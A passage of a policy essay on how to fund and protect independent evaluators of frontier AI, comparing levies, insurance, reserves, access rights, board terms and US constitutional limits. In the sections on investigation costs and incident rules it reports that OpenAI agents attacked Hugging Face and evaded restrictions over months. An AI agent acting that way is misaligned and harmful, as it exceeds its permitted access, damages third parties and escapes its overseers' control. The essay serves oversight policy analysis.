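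Kalkar and colleagues would adapt the idea by having the fund administrator choose the reviewers and pay them from the protected reserve. These panels would mainly settle technical disputes over an earlier evaluation. The law would still have to define what justifies a review.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance in place of verifiers that developers choose and pay. A lenient verifier may keep its client and lose nothing when the system causes harm, but an insurer that underestimates the risk must pay claims from its own capital. The insurer therefore has a reason to inspect a developer carefully and charge more for dangerous practices.

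Insurers may also invest in safety that their customers neglect. In another essay, the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which protects its neighbours as well as its owner. The owner has little reason to pay for the neighbours' protection, but a company that insures most of the street has a reason to. An insurer covering several AI developers might similarly pay for safety research that would help all of them.

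Insurers have less incentive to buy evaluations when a disaster could cost far more than the policy covers. Suppose an evaluation costs $3 million and would cut the yearly chance of a $500 million loss from 2 to 1 per cent. An insurer liable for the whole loss would save $5 million on average and should buy the evaluation. If the same evaluation instead cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, society would save $100 million on average, but an insurer liable for only the first $1 billion would save $1 million and would not buy it.

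There may also be few willing insurers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot price AI risks because they cannot see how their customers use and control their systems. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security. Compulsory insurance might therefore have to rely on independent evaluation before it could replace such evaluation.

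Two variations try to fill the gap. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure against AI disasters and charge developers above a computing threshold a fee for each training run, based on its risk. Developers could not shop for a lenient insurer, but they could lobby the government over the fee. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests requiring developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance, receive regular payments, and lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. Someone would have to decide whether an event met the definition, and a great deal of money would depend on the decision.

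Insurers also don't have to report to the public. An insurer can demand a developer's records as a condition of coverage, but both companies may want to keep a serious fault quiet because publishing it could help people who sue.

| Proposal | Who pays and who holds the money | Who assigns the evaluator | Who can cut or end it | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory pool (Kalkar and colleagues) | Companies pay by law; a separate administrator holds the money | The administrator's committee | A public body approves the budget; legislators can change the law | Political control of the budget and of IVOs' status |
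| Arm's-length levy (Rosenbacke and colleagues) | Companies and investors that join; a pooled account | The body's members judge answers themselves | Contributors can leave | Nobody has to take part |
| Assessment fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | AI companies, with some charitable money; a nonprofit | The fund | Contributors can leave | Income follows investment and goodwill |
| Skilled-person review | The firm under review | The regulator, or the firm with its approval | The regulator can decline to order a review | The regulator's willingness to act |
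| Compulsory insurance | Developers pay premiums to insurers | The insurer | Insurers can refuse cover; developers can switch | Losses above the policy limit, and secrecy |

### A $100 million budget under pressure

Suppose an oversight body needs $100 million a year, and five companies pay 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of it. If the largest company dislikes a report and refuses to pay, the body loses $30 million. It would lose the same amount if a legislature that funded it by yearly vote disliked the report and cut its budget by 30 per cent.

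| Funding | Available that year | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contributions | $70 million | The gap lasts until the company returns or others give more |
| Compulsory levy that reallocates the missing share | $100 million | The other four pay 43 per cent more until the company pays what it owes |
| Voluntary contributions with a separate two-year reserve of $200 million | $100 million | The reserve falls by $30 million a year and lasts six years and eight months |
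| Yearly vote, after a 30 per cent cut | $70 million | The cut lasts until the legislature reverses it |

If a legislature votes on an AI oversight body's budget each year, it can leave the body as poor as a voluntary fund that has lost its biggest contributor. Public funding therefore changes who can punish the body without making the punishment less severe.

The reallocating levy protects the body's funding at the expense of the companies that obey the law, which would pay about $35.7 million, $28.6 million, $21.4 million and $14.3 million. If the second-largest company then refused to pay as well, the smallest would owe about $22 million instead of its original $10 million, and might well refuse too. Reallocation can cover a short funding gap, but the law also needs quick enforcement, with interest and penalties for late payment.

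The reserve in the table is two years' funding held in cash, on top of running costs. If the companies only promised the money, the largest could break its promise and the body would be back to $70 million a year. If they paid in advance but the body spent the money on its first two years of work, nothing would be left for the third. Collecting the reserve over four years would raise the companies' total bill to $150 million a year for those four years. The reserve would protect the body from a legislative cut only if the body could spend it without another vote, and even then legislators could pass a law to take it.

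A cut can also do disproportionate damage. Suppose the body divides a $100 million budget into $60 million for core verification, $15 million for the protected reserve, $10 million for shared methods and new entrants, $5 million for public reporting and $10 million for administration. It could absorb a $30 million cut by eliminating the reserve, shared methods and new entrants, and public reporting. Every planned evaluation would go ahead, but there would be no money to repeat a doubtful one, investigate an accident, train new evaluators or publish the overall results. A law could guard against this by fixing a minimum share for the protected reserve.

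The 20 per cent limit on contributors that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would rule out this budget. With five contributors, each would have to pay exactly 20 per cent. If the smallest could afford only $10 million, the others could pay no more than that, and the budget would fall to $50 million. The limit works better with more contributors. If investors supplied $15 million, the two largest companies could pay $20 million each and the other three could pay their original shares.

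### What an investigation costs

The investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face gives some idea of what $100 million could buy. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI over six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that their analysis ran to 91 pages.

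flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, a blog post hostile to METR, puts the value of the free tokens the investigators used at $400,000. It also quotes METR's advertisement for an incident investigator, with a salary of between $402,048 and $578,583 a year. If three people on that pay each spent six weeks on the visits, analysis and writing, their salaries would cost about $140,000 to $200,000. With the tokens, the investigation would cost roughly $540,000 to $600,000 before overheads.

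On this estimate, the tokens were worth at least twice as much as the labour. If a fund paid salaries but evaluators still had to ask developers for free computing, the developers being audited would control the more expensive resource. The fund could instead buy the computing, or the law could require developers to supply it.

OpenAI's own, much larger inquiry used 3 million hours of processor time. Experts cited in Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) valued that time at $4 million to $15 million, and probably about $7 million. A protected reserve of $15 million could pay for about 25 investigations on METR's scale but, at the $7 million estimate, only two on OpenAI's.

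The whole budget would be large by the standards of today's nonprofits. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. METR has since raised roughly $71 million, partly to investigate incidents, according to its *Updates*.

### Writing access into law

Besides funding, an evaluator needs a right to see the evidence. Under the plan by Kalkar and colleagues, the IVO lists the information it needs before testing begins, and the designation body checks that the request is proportionate. A company that objects must propose an alternative. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. This procedure is modeled on the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Under that law, researchers must show that they need the data they request, and platforms may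 offer other data instead.

The right of access has to cover everyone who holds relevant information. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside software company for data about its own automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely data, which hampered the audits. A hospital or bank that uses a developer's model could be similarly unable to answer an evaluator's questions, so the law should require the developer to answer them.

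Some companies will still withhold evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would let an IVO report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a company could not pass by hiding records. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may, when a company refuses access without a good reason. The first approach is fairer when the records never existed, but the second deters withholding more strongly. Either approach needs a consequence, because a developer that can release a model after a finding of "insufficient evidence" may prefer that finding to a bad one.

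Evaluators also need room to follow up on what they discover. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting them choose their own methods and adjust their scope during the work. A plan fixed in advance makes this harder, but it prevents an evaluator from changing the test to suit the result. Kalkar and colleagues offer a sensible compromise, in which the evaluator may explore further but must report those findings separately from the results of the planned tests.

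The timing of access also matters, because leading developers release a new model about every two months, and a yearly audit's findings could be five releases out of date before the next audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends yearly or twice-yearly reviews of slow-changing matters such as management and security, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily.

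The Hugging Face investigation shows why incidents need their own rule. METR's team focused mostly on one week in July, but Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's agents had been evading restrictions since May, when engineers first noticed some of the unauthorised traffic. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed that companies log such incidents and open the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* suggested making investigations compulsory above a set level of severity. Investigators would then not need the company's invitation or have to accept its terms.

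### A right to publish

Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and the designation body, and also to a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. Policymakers would see combined results from many evaluations, without company names. The public would get a statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limitations.

Releasing only a short public statement protects secrets well, but it could leave out the reasoning that outsiders need to judge the result. A law could instead make publication the default. The company would have perhaps 30 days to request specific deletions, and the arbitration authority would decide any dispute. If the company missed the deadline, the evaluator could publish.

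The law could also require every report to disclose how much the deletions matter. METR did this voluntarily in the Hugging Face case, stating at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

### Terms and dismissal

The leaders of the oversight body, the committee that assigns the work, and the evaluators all need protection. Fixed terms help protect the leaders and the committee, but the length and timing of the terms matter. If the president appoints a five-person board to five-year terms, with one term ending each year, a president who serves four years will choose four of the five members. With ten-year terms, one ending every two years, the same president will choose only two. With three-year terms, as in the plan by Rosenbacke and colleagues, a single president could replace the whole board.

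With long terms, a member chosen for expertise in 2026 might still be serving in 2036, when that expertise could be out of date. But a board can hire technical staff with current knowledge, so its members mainly need judgement and independence. A single term without reappointment would free members from having to please whoever decides on renewals, a pressure Hamilton feared for judges on short commissions. The law should let members stay on for a limited time if nobody appoints a successor, so that a government can't stop the board's work by leaving seats empty.

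Letting only fellow members dismiss a colleague keeps funders and politicians out of the decision, but it may give a majority too much power. On a board of five, three of the other four could expel a dissenter. An unpopular member would be protected by rules that require a hearing before someone outside the board and a stated cause, which could be misconduct or a hidden conflict of interest but should never be a disputed finding.

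An evaluator who works inside a company is effectively dismissed if they lose access. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose barring the company from dismissing the person with the power to stop its work, and ordinary evaluators need a similar rule. A company could suspend an evaluator's access at once if it had evidence of a leak, but it would have to give its reasons to the arbitration authority, and the fund would keep paying the evaluator until the authority ruled.

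### Is this affordable, and who would control it?

Koivula and Tlaie's formula would raise $100 million a year from a handful of companies that can afford it. They compare each company's contribution to what large American companies typically pay their financial auditors. The burden would be heavier for small developers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a start-up might abandon a product if it could not manage even a basic audit. Sliding fees would lower the bill, but staff would still have to spend time answering questions.

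A shortage of skilled people is a harder problem. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare auditing in nine industries and estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. At the salaries METR advertised, 200 people would cost $80 million to $116 million a year, which could use up the entire budget. They suggest that public bodies run the most safety-critical tests, which need deep access to a model, and supervise private auditors who do much of the rest. Their comparison shows how industries divide the work but does not measure which division produces better audits.

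Even if fees were compulsory, companies could still try to capture the body by lobbying over the fee formula or offering jobs to its staff. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give technical advice on what an evaluation should cover but not vote on who gets the work. They also point to the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Separate committees oversee its research and review the results. A mixture of public and industry money could similarly help protect an AI body from capture, unless both funders wanted the same thing.

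Regular checks could keep a secure body from becoming complacent. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an independent audit of the fund be published every year and that the designation body recheck a random sample of evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that supervisors record their decisions not to act, so that others can review them. These checks would test how well the body works without making its income depend on whether powerful people like its findings.

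Legislators could also set an expiry date for the levy, which would force them to review it. But opponents could then end the funding by doing nothing.

### What the American Constitution allows

*Trump v. Slaughter* is a reason to keep the evaluators and their fund separate from any regulator that licenses or fines developers. Congress has a better chance of protecting the leaders of a fact-finding body from dismissal by the president than the leaders of such a regulator.

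Having a private body run the fund would not entirely avoid the problem. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a compulsory charge on telephone companies that a private nonprofit helps to administer. The Court stressed that Congress had limited the charge and that a government agency, not the nonprofit, made the final decisions. A pooled levy for AI oversight could follow that model. But the levy would be easier to challenge if its private administrator had more freedom to set fees, and giving an agency more control over the fees could also give the president more control over them.

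Compulsory access also has limits. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest records to the police on demand, because owners who refused could be penalised without first having a chance to get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. An arbitration authority could provide that chance, though a company would probably need some right to go to court afterwards. Under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), if the government discloses trade secrets it promised to keep confidential, it may have to compensate the company. A law should therefore promise no more secrecy than evaluators can honour.

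States have more freedom over tenure, because the federal rule on the president's removal power does not apply to state officials. A state could charge developers a levy and give the oversight body's leaders long terms and protection from removal, as far as its constitution allows. Congress could still override such a law, and the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would displace some state AI laws.
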